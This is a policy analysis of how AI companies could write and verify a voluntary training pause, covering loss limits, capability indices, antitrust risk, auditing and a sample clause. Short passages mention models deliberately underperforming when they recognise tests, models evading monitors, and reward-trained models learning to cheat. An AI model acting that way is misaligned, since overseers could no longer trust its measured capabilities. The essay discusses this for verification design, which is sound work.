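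OpenAI published the losses of 13 models on a fixed set of text from its own codebase, which it had kept out of their training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times faster. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one, so companies may have little time to agree on a limit in that range.

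The faster rate is based on less than a year of models. Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small. A small test set is a problem if the limit is a precise number. If the losses on individual tokens typically vary by about 1.5 around their average, a test on 10,000 tokens has a typical error of 0.015, equal to eight months of progress at the old rate. A test on a million tokens would cut the error to 0.0015.

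A given fall in loss is also hard to interpret. Loss cannot reach zero because some text is inherently unpredictable, and Pachocki lists the unknown floor among the proposal's challenges. A model that goes from 0.76 to 0.68 has removed half of the reducible loss if the floor is 0.60, but only a seventh if the floor is 0.20.

### Why companies cannot compare loss per token

Companies divide text into tokens in different ways. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* gives the size of two vocabularies: GPT-3 uses about 50,000 distinct tokens and GPT-4 about 100,000. A longer token is usually harder to predict because it contains more text. Consider two models that read the same 12,000-byte file:

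| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bytes per token | 4 | 3 |
| Tokens in the file | 3,000 | 4,000 |
| Loss per token | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Loss per byte | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Total loss on the file | 6,000 | 6,400 |

Model B is the worse predictor, although its lower loss per token makes it look more advanced. The total loss also determines how far a model can compress a file, which is why Pachocki describes pretraining as training a compressor. Model A could compress the file to about 1,080 bytes and Model B to about 1,150.

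Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Measured by loss per token, Anthropic would therefore look much closer to the limit than it is. Defenders of the proposal replied that this is easy to adjust for. The same problem may affect OpenAI's own curve, because the company changed its tokenizer with GPT-4o and may not have corrected for the change. If the newer tokens are longer, the uncorrected figures understate the progress made in 2024.

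A shared test set would remove most of these difficulties. A third party would give every company's pretrained model the same text in the same format and report the loss per byte. Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could assemble one fairly easily. OpenAI and Anthropic each test on their own code, so outsiders can compare how fast the two companies' losses fall but not the losses themselves. A shared set should also contain more than code, because a model's loss on code may reveal little about its knowledge of biology.

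The third party would have to keep the text secret. A company under a limit wants to score badly, and if it knew the text, it could train its model to predict that particular text poorly. On most tests, the risk is instead that a company that has seen the questions will score too well.

### What loss leaves out

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December and published the company's own loss curve. Kaplan calls loss "an excellent research tool" but sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning. Developers can shift it by changing how they train a model or format the test. A limit on loss would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous because a model that learns from its scores may learn to cheat.

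Kaplan supports the first point with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many tests:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have prohibited GPT-4.5 and permitted o3, which scored 12 points higher. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

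These figures are a strong argument against using loss alone, but they come from a period when OpenAI's pretraining barely improved. Mowshowitz notes that loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress between them came from post-training. Epoch AI found that the best models' scores rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards, as reasoning models arrived. OpenAI's loss curve shows no such acceleration. A loss limit would have restrained very little in 2024 and 2025, but it could restrain much more now that loss is falling quickly.

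Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who doubts that loss is exactly the right measure but thinks it is much better than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

### Kaplan's three measures

Kaplan would track several indicators each for models' overall capability, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic would share data with OpenAI and other companies, and keep working with outside evaluators who audit its efforts. Kaplan acknowledges that the evidence is preliminary and circumstantial, and that there is no solid science of alignment yet.

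An index is the obvious way to measure overall capability. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on how Anthropic uses the index, explains that it relies on item response theory, which is also used to design school exams. The method estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model together, so an evaluator can compare models that took different tests. In the simplest version of the method, each extra point of ability multiplies a model's odds of success by the same factor.

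The method works badly once models answer nearly every test question correctly. Doubling a model's odds of answering correctly raises its score from 50% to 67% on a test of medium difficulty, but only from 99% to 99.5% on an easy one. A few mislabelled questions on the easy test could therefore change the estimate as much as a real improvement would.

Models also outgrow tests quickly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in fifteen months, models went from succeeding about 20% of the time to nearly always succeeding on CORE-Bench, which tests whether an AI can reproduce the results of published research. METR measures how long a task a model can complete, in hours of human work, and could say only that the figure for Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours. That result would prove that a company had broken a promise to stay below 8 hours, but it would not show whether the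 company had broken a promise to stay below 40.

An evaluator can measure a model's ability to evade monitoring by telling it to carry out a hidden task and counting how often the monitor notices. The result depends on the monitor as well as the model, so a company could stay within a limit by building a better monitor. This would serve the purpose of the pledge, unlike most substitution.

Measures of how much AI speeds up research can differ widely. Anthropic regularly asks its models to make a small training program run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. But when Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March, the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce around 4 times as much as they could without AI, and the company thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Anthropic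 would be far over a limit of "ten times" on the first measure and well under it on the second, so a pledge has to specify the exact test.

A pledge that uses several measures also needs a rule for when only some of them cross their limits. The safest rule is to stop work when any one does. A company would then gain less by moving effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning, but one faulty test could halt its work.

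### Making a model look weaker

If a pause limits how capable a model may be, a company benefits when its model performs worse on the test than in use. Larsen and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a very capable model never produces the letter Z. The model assigns zero probability to any token containing a Z, so its loss on ordinary text is infinite.

An auditor would notice that trick immediately, but a company could do something similar on a smaller scale. Suppose a model has a true loss of 0.69 and the limit is 0.70. The company trains the model to give one token in fifty, perhaps the dates in code comments, a twentieth of its usual probability. This adds about 3 to the loss on each of those tokens and 0.06 to the average. The model now measures 0.75 and is almost as useful as before.

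To catch this, Larsen and colleagues propose that technically skilled auditors read the training code and datasets. The auditors could also train the model briefly to bring out abilities that the company had hidden. If the loss on dates falls back to normal after a few minutes of training, the model could probably predict them all along. Some cases would remain open to dispute. For example, a company might train its model to predict several tokens at once and say it has good engineering reasons for doing so.

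Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thinks it must be easy to raise loss while barely harming the abilities a company cares about. Davidmanheim replies that most other measures are easier to manipulate. This seems right for test scores. *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution* (2026) reports that scores on many standard tests depend strongly on how much the tests' wording overlaps with the training data, so a company could lower its model's scores by choosing different training text.

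A model might also answer badly on purpose if it recognises a capability test, and Pachocki expects models to become better at recognising when someone is testing them. Loss is probably safer from this, because the tester reads probabilities directly from the pretrained model and does not ask it to attempt a task. After reinforcement learning, evaluators have to rely much more on the model's cooperation.

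### A breach discovered after training

Under a limit on capability, unlike a limit on starting training runs, a company can't know for certain that it has crossed the line until the model already exists. This is partly why MIRI's draft agreement limits compute instead.

Developers are less likely to cross a limit by surprise if it is set on loss rather than test scores. They can forecast a model's loss from smaller runs and plan to stay above the limit. They can also test each checkpoint during the run and stop early, but they need to leave a margin because loss usually drops faster when they lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining. A checkpoint from the middle of the run can therefore look safer than the finished model will be. The results of reinforcement learning are harder to forecast, so developers are more likely to cross a limit based on an index unexpectedly.

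Larsen and colleagues analyse a simple version of Pachocki's proposal, in which developers train no models with lower loss for at least the next few months. A company could word that version like this:

> Until the auditor confirms that we have reached the milestone, we will not train a model whose loss per byte on the auditor's private test set is lower than that of our best model on the cut-off date. We will test every checkpoint. If a checkpoint's loss is below this limit, we will stop the run, tell the auditor within a day, and neither use that checkpoint nor train it further.

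If the company secures the model and does not use it, the pledge could treat a small, unintended breach of the capability limit as grounds for consultation, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under their 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests.

Outsiders cannot check any of this because customers see a model only after post-training and usually cannot read its probabilities. The auditor therefore needs access to the pretrained weights. Publishing the losses can also help competitors, since Pachocki acknowledges that OpenAI's figures give them a clearer picture of where the company stands. An auditor can mostly avoid this by reporting only whether a model is above or below the limit.

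### Progress that accumulates out of sight

Under a loss limit, researchers keep finding better training methods, but the company cannot apply them fully until the limit rises. The stock of unused methods is called an algorithmic overhang or software overhang.

At the 2026 rate, six months of progress lowers loss by about 0.08. If a company stopped at 0.70 for six months while its research continued at full speed, its first run afterwards might reach about 0.62. The jump would probably be smaller, because researchers can test some methods properly only in very large runs. But even half that jump would cover most of the progress the limit was meant to hold back, and leave little time to study the models in between.

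The unused methods are also dangerous while the limit is in force. They could be stolen, and Larsen and colleagues warn that a company that decided to break the standard could very quickly return to something close to its original course. A company also needs fewer and fewer chips to train a model at the limit, and can use the rest for post-training. Direct limits on algorithm research would reduce the overhang, but they are much harder to check.

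Other ways of slowing down have overhangs too. A cap on research compute leaves a company with chips it can return to research, and a waiting period leaves it with capable models it has not yet used. Larsen and colleagues expect Pachocki's limit to create a bit less overhang than a cap on all capabilities, because post-training can continue and some of the progress reaches finished models gradually.

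### Why the AI Futures Project supports the limit anyway

Larsen and colleagues conclude that a loss limit would be good, but not as good as other pacing proposals. An overhang does net harm only if the faster progress afterward outweighs the time gained beforehand, and developers might never release the whole overhang at once if the limit lasts or rises slowly. They expect that people would notice flagrant gaming and that the industry could then amend the standard. Nobody knows which loss is dangerous, which makes it hard to decide when to slow down, but this does not trouble them because they think the time to do so has already come.

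Kaplan's main objection is that loss ignores post-training. Larsen and colleagues reply that this makes the limit incomplete but not harmful, and that once companies have agreed on one real limit, they can add others. The risk is that companies adopt the loss limit and then resist anything stronger on the ground that they are already pacing themselves. Larsen and colleagues think the value of having a standard most likely outweighs this risk. Their argument is weaker if post-training alone can produce AI that does research better than people, which they find plausible, because a company could then build such AI without breaking the limit, in the period when the limit mattered most.

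Stein-Perlman calls limits on the models a company may create a fundamentally bad way to slow down, and prefers caps on research compute. Stein-Perlman also doubts that anyone will soon find strong evidence that it is safe to resume, which is a serious problem for Pachocki's milestone. A company could build a successor to chain-of-thought monitors and show that it catches every misbehaviour in the tests, without knowing whether it would catch a model that recognised the tests. Larsen and colleagues note that Pachocki does not say who would decide whether that is good enough, and they would support the limit only if a reasonable third party were the judge.

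## Writing the clause and checking it

The table rates each unit on the same five questions. "Good" always means good for the drafter, so a unit that leaves few substitutes rates well on that question.

| Unit | Can outsiders see it? | Can a verifier measure it? | Does it track the danger? | Does it leave few substitutes? | Does checking spare secrets? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Run start | Poor: schedules are private | Good: the scheduler dates every job | Poor: research continues | Poor: older models can get more post-training | Good: only a date |
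| Compute per model | Fair: large sites are visible, their purpose isn't | Fair: chip-hours can be off by a quarter | Fair: better methods loosen it | Fair: experiments, more computing per task | Good: only a yes or no |
| Research compute | Poor: research chips look like any others | Fair: off by perhaps six percentage points | Good: slows experiments and training | Fair: relabelled projects, contractors | Fair: auditors read job records |
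| Kinds of research | Poor: ideas leave little trace | Poor: depends on forecasts | Good: covers the methods themselves | Fair: the same advance by another route | Poor: auditors see the methods |
| Release and internal use | Good for release, poor for internal use | Good for release, fair for internal use | Poor for release, fair for internal use | Poor: research with the previous model | Good for release, fair for internal use |
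| Measured capability | Poor: customers see only finished models | Fair: precise on a private test, but open to gaming | Fair: loss misses post-training | Fair: post-training, under a loss limit | Fair: auditors need the weights |

These ratings are judgements, and adding them up would be misleading because a poor rating on measurement can be enough to ruin a pledge. A company has little reason to keep its promise if nobody can tell whether its rival is keeping a similar one.

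### Choosing two limits

Suppose two companies, Larch and Tern, want to pause for six months from 15 January 2027. Larch has computing power equal to 100,000 standard chips, and Tern has 60,000.

The main limit caps the compute used to train any one model, counted from a cut-off date. It also covers the start of new runs, and an auditor can check it by accounting for large blocks of chips. Better training methods will make the limit less restrictive, but not by much in six months.

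Its largest gap is that it doesn't restrict research. Larch could keep running experiments and save the results for July, creating the software overhang that Lifland warns about. The second limit therefore caps capabilities research at 15% of each company's computing power.

The research limit would also leave a gap on its own. Without the training limit, Larch could put its whole allowance of 15,000 chips into a single training run and reach about 9.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in six months, which is close to a frontier run.

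A simpler pledge would require both companies to use all their computing power to serve customers. Lifland and colleagues suggest this as a way to enforce a temporary pause. The auditor would not have to separate safety research from capabilities research, because neither would be allowed. But the companies want the pause partly to do safety research, so they need a pledge that permits it. A waiting period before internal use would add little, since the training limit already keeps both companies from producing a much stronger model.

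### Terms, numbers and permitted work

The pledge defines training as pretraining, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, distillation, merging, and anything else that changes a model's weights. The Paris Agreement on Iran's nuclear program shows why listing specific activities helps: Iran had to ask openly for an exemption from its list. The catch-all covers methods nobody has invented yet. A short general definition would be easier to explain to the public, but the companies would probably argue about what it covers within weeks.

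Each model may be trained with at most 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, counted from 1 December 2026. That date is before the announcement, so neither company can rush a run through before counting starts. If power readings show that the chips ran at between 35% and 45% of full speed, an auditor who assumes 40% could estimate as much as 5.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a company exactly at the limit. The auditor therefore reports a breach only when the estimate is above 6.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 30% over the limit. A dishonest company could use that margin, but its model would still have only about a fifteenth of the compute of a 10²⁶ FLOP run.

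For research, the six-point margin puts the breach line at 21%. This is more generous, since a company can exceed its allowance by 40% before anyone can prove it. A promise of 9% would suit companies that distrust each other, but it would leave less computing power for honest research. The allowance is a percentage of computing power on 1 December, so buying chips or leaving them idle does not raise it.

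The clause permits four kinds of work: serving customers without training on the results, screening for misuse, testing finished models, and safety projects that the auditor has approved. Everything else counts as capabilities work. Listing what is prohibited instead would give researchers more freedom and spare the auditor many small decisions, but it would also let a company start any project the drafter had not thought of.

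The clause has no general exemption for safety training, because purpose is hard to check, as the dispute over Russia's 9M729 missile showed. Each existing model can still receive up to 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of further training, which should be enough for most repairs.

### Why the companies sign separately

Rivals that agree to stop developing products may break US antitrust law, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harms, but they automatically condemn a few kinds, including agreements to limit output. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) warns that a court could treat a joint pause as one of these.

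Safety might not be a defence. The Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks from AI, but a company's lawyers also have to consider years of litigation and damages of three times the loss.

The legal risk of a pause is low if each company decides alone and high if the companies sign a formal agreement. Separate contracts with a shared auditor are easier to defend than a formal agreement, but they are still risky if one company's test results can halt another's work. Felstead points out that the commitments, notification and verification that make a pause effective also help to prove that an agreement exists.

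Customers have already sued over much less than a written agreement. On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of illegally agreeing to slow down. Their evidence included the other companies' public support for an essay by Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

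Larch and Tern each sign a separate contract with the same auditor. The two contracts have the same wording, and neither mentions the other company. This should reduce the antitrust risk but not remove it, because a court can infer an agreement from matching conduct and contacts between rivals. A single joint contract would let each company enforce the other's promise, which is an advantage if the government has approved the arrangement.

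Before signing, each company should ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan. Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a special exemption for AI safety, but many welcomed guidance, and several mentioned these letters. One expert thought that even guidance shouldn't let safety benefits offset harm to competition. A favourable letter would not prevent customers or state attorneys general from suing.

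The federal agencies may also issue general guidance on collaboration between competitors. They took comments until 21 May on replacing the guidelines they had withdrawn, according to the Justice Department's *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment* (2026). A broad antitrust exemption looks less likely. AI companies asked Congress and regulators for one, and the administration's response is quoted in the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both safety rules and permission to agree on limits.

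A 2015 federal law gives narrower protection to companies that share information about cyber threats, and the Office of Sen. Schiff (2026) describes a July bill modeled on it for threats involving AI. But warning a rival about an attack is very different from agreeing to stop training models.

### What the bills in Congress would limit

A law requiring the pause would largely remove the antitrust problem, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution, though an unlikely one in the near term. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious proposals now before Congress, which restrict different activities.

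Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act restricts release. A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model.

The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, comes closest to limiting development itself. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal AI testing body, require companies to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs". Those bounds could apply to training compute, research compute or measured capability, so someone would still have to define the unit. CAISI could also require human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to ban fully automated AI research. The emergency powers would apply almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months.

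The revised version of Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. The July version defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later substantial modifications (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). According to Sam McCandlish, most of Anthropic's 2026 models would fall below that threshold. The bill lets officials raise the threshold but doesn't mention lowering it, even though better methods make a lower threshold necessary.

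The July version also lets the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use if the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order expires after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the Secretary can renew a final order only after a new finding. Expiry dates are a good way to stop a pause from continuing after the reasons for it have gone. They suit emergency orders better than voluntary pauses, because a company might let a voluntary pause lapse.

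The bills also show how a definition of the parties can fail. A June draft in the House covered only developers with gross revenue above $50 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, so a well-funded company with no products could have trained a frontier model without any duties under the bill. *Congress moves at tech pace* explains that the FRONTIER Act closed this gap by removing the revenue test from its lowest tier. Larch and Tern's pledge similarly depends on who does the computing, regardless of revenue.

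### The auditor and the evidence

Each company first submits a declaration listing, as of 1 December, all the chips it owns or rents, every site with more than 1,000 of them, all running jobs, and a hash of each model's weights. During the pause, the auditor can see scheduler logs, code, datasets, checkpoints, power records, and payments to cloud providers and contractors. A schedule to the contract lists these records, and the auditor publishes any refusal to provide them.

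Both companies pay the auditor for the full period at the start and can dismiss it only by ending the pledge. Government evaluators would have more authority, and the SAFE AI Act would place them inside companies. But a private auditor can start in January, and two companies can hire one without waiting for Congress.

The auditor has to be careful about what information it passes on. The Justice Department recently settled a case against Agri Stats, which allegedly collected meat producers' data and distributed it in a way that helped them raise prices and cut output. The American Action Forum, a Washington think tank, says the settlement shows the need for guidance on sharing information among competitors. Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) reports that the department also filed statements early this year in two cases about a third-party benchmarking service.

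Larch and Tern's auditor therefore publishes one of three results every two weeks: "kept", "breached" or "under review". The public would learn more if the auditor published the research shares, as Dean and Larsen propose. But each company would also learn how much its rival was investing in research, so the companies should ask about publishing the shares in their request for a business review letter.

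Every two weeks, each chief executive also certifies that the company has kept both limits. The certification makes it easier to hold a company liable for deception. The FTC can act against companies that mislead consumers, and investors can sue if a listed company deceives them about something important to its value. A promise is hard to prove false, because if a company breaks it in May, a court still has to ask whether the company meant to keep it in January. A certification such as "Since 15 January we have trained no model past the limit" is about the past, so the company's own records can prove it false.

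A law written for AI could go further. According to *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, the June House draft would have made even smaller developers liable for knowingly false statements. Until a similar bill passes, the certificates give a chief executive a strong reason to check the figures before signing.

### Disputes, changes and the end

The auditor decides whether the pause covers a job. A company that disagrees can appeal to an arbitrator named in the contract, who has ten days to rule, and the disputed work stops until then. The company has to show that its work is allowed, because it has the records and chose to make the promise. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the government has to justify an emergency order at an expedited hearing.

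A private forum like the US-Soviet commission might produce fewer public accusations, but regular private meetings between Larch and Tern would increase their antitrust risk. The "under review" result provides some of the same benefit because a company can correct a mistake before the auditor announces a finding.

Either company can tighten its own limits immediately. To loosen them or withdraw, it must give 30 days' public notice and obey the existing limits during that time. This notice requirement replaces a clause that would free Larch automatically if Tern broke its promise. Such a clause would protect Larch sooner, but it would tie one company's output to the other's conduct, a kind of link Felstead warns about. A general right to withdraw lets Larch respond to a breach by Tern without the text tying Larch's output to Tern's conduct.

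The pause ends on a fixed date. Lifland calls the alternative "conditional pacing", in which a company slows down only while some condition holds, such as a high score in a risk assessment. That ties the slowdown more closely to the danger, but one company might have to pause while the other carried on. Larch and Tern can each extend the pause by announcing it before the end date, and they could ask the auditor to run monthly capability tests to help them decide whether to extend it.

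The limits then rise in steps over three months. The training limit doubles each month, reaching 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the third, and the research limit rises by ten percentage points a month to 45%. The rise is gradual because if both limits ended at once, Larch could use all its chips and six months of saved research to complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run in about a month. Ending both at once would, however, be simpler and would help the companies catch up with rivals that never paused.

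### The finished clause

> From 15 January to 14 July 2027: (1) We will not train any model past 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, counting together all jobs linked by weights since 1 December 2026. Training includes pretraining, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (including generating the model's attempts), distillation, merging and anything else that changes weights. (2) In each two-week period, capabilities work will use at most 15% of the computing power we had on 1 December 2026 (the "research limit"). All computing counts toward this limit except serving customers without training on the results, misuse screening, testing finished models and safety projects the auditor has approved. (3) "We" includes companies we control and anyone computing for us. Doubtful cases count. (4) We will declare every site with over 1,000 chips, open the listed records to the auditor and certify compliance every two weeks.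 Concealment is a breach. (5) The auditor will report a breach when estimates exceed the training limit by 30% or the research limit by six percentage points. An arbitrator will decide appeals within ten days, and the disputed work will stop until then. (6) We may tighten limits immediately, but may loosen them or withdraw only after 30 days' public notice. (7) From 15 July, the training limit will double each month and the research limit will rise by ten percentage points each month. Both limits end on 15 October.

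### Three doubtful events

In March, Larch does a large post-training run, using reinforcement learning to improve a model it pretrained last year. It reports 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the limit. The scheduler log shows 10,000 chips running for three weeks, which implies between 5.4 × 10²⁴ and 9.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, depending on how efficiently they ran. The low end is above the limit but below the breach line, so the auditor can't reach a finding from chip-hours alone.

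The auditor asks how many tokens the model generated and how many it was trained on. The model, which has 400 billion active parameters, generated 5 trillion tokens of attempts, using 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Larch then trained it on the best 1.25 trillion of those tokens, using another 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Larch had reported only the training compute, but the clause also counts the compute used to generate the attempts. The total is therefore 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the auditor reports a breach. Larch would have had a reasonable defence if paragraph 1 had not included the words in brackets.

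According to its log, Tern uses 8,400 of its 60,000 chips, or 14%, for capabilities work. While checking payments, the auditor finds a contractor that tests training data for Tern and asks where it does the work. The contractor has been renting 3,000 chips at a site missing from Tern's declaration. The auditor then compares the contractor's results with Tern's dataset lists and finds that a current training job uses them.

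The contractor was computing for Tern, so its chips count toward Tern's total, bringing it to 11,400, or 19%. This is over the research limit but within the margin for error, so the auditor tells Tern to bring the figure down and does not report a breach of that limit. But Tern also had to declare any site with more than 1,000 chips working for it, and it left out one with 3,000. The auditor reports the omission as a breach and does not have to decide whether Tern hid the site or forgot it.

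**A model trained by a subsidiary.** On 1 March Larch buys a small robotics company that is training its own model. The company had used 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP since 1 December, and it uses another 3 × 10²⁴ after the purchase. Larch reports only the second figure, because it did not control the company before March.

The auditor asks when Larch took control, who paid for the earlier training, and whether the later jobs used the same weights. Larch paid for none of the training before the purchase, but the later jobs did use the same weights. The clause can be read two ways. The count could start when the robotics company became part of "we", or it could include the model's training since 1 December. Doubtful cases count, so the auditor uses the full 7 × 10²⁴ and reports a breach.

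Larch stops the training and appeals. The arbitrator should probably uphold the finding, since Larch's reading would let a company buy partly trained models from start-ups and finish them during the pause. But Larch did not hide anything, and the drafter could have prevented the dispute by adding one sentence: "A model we acquire keeps its training total."
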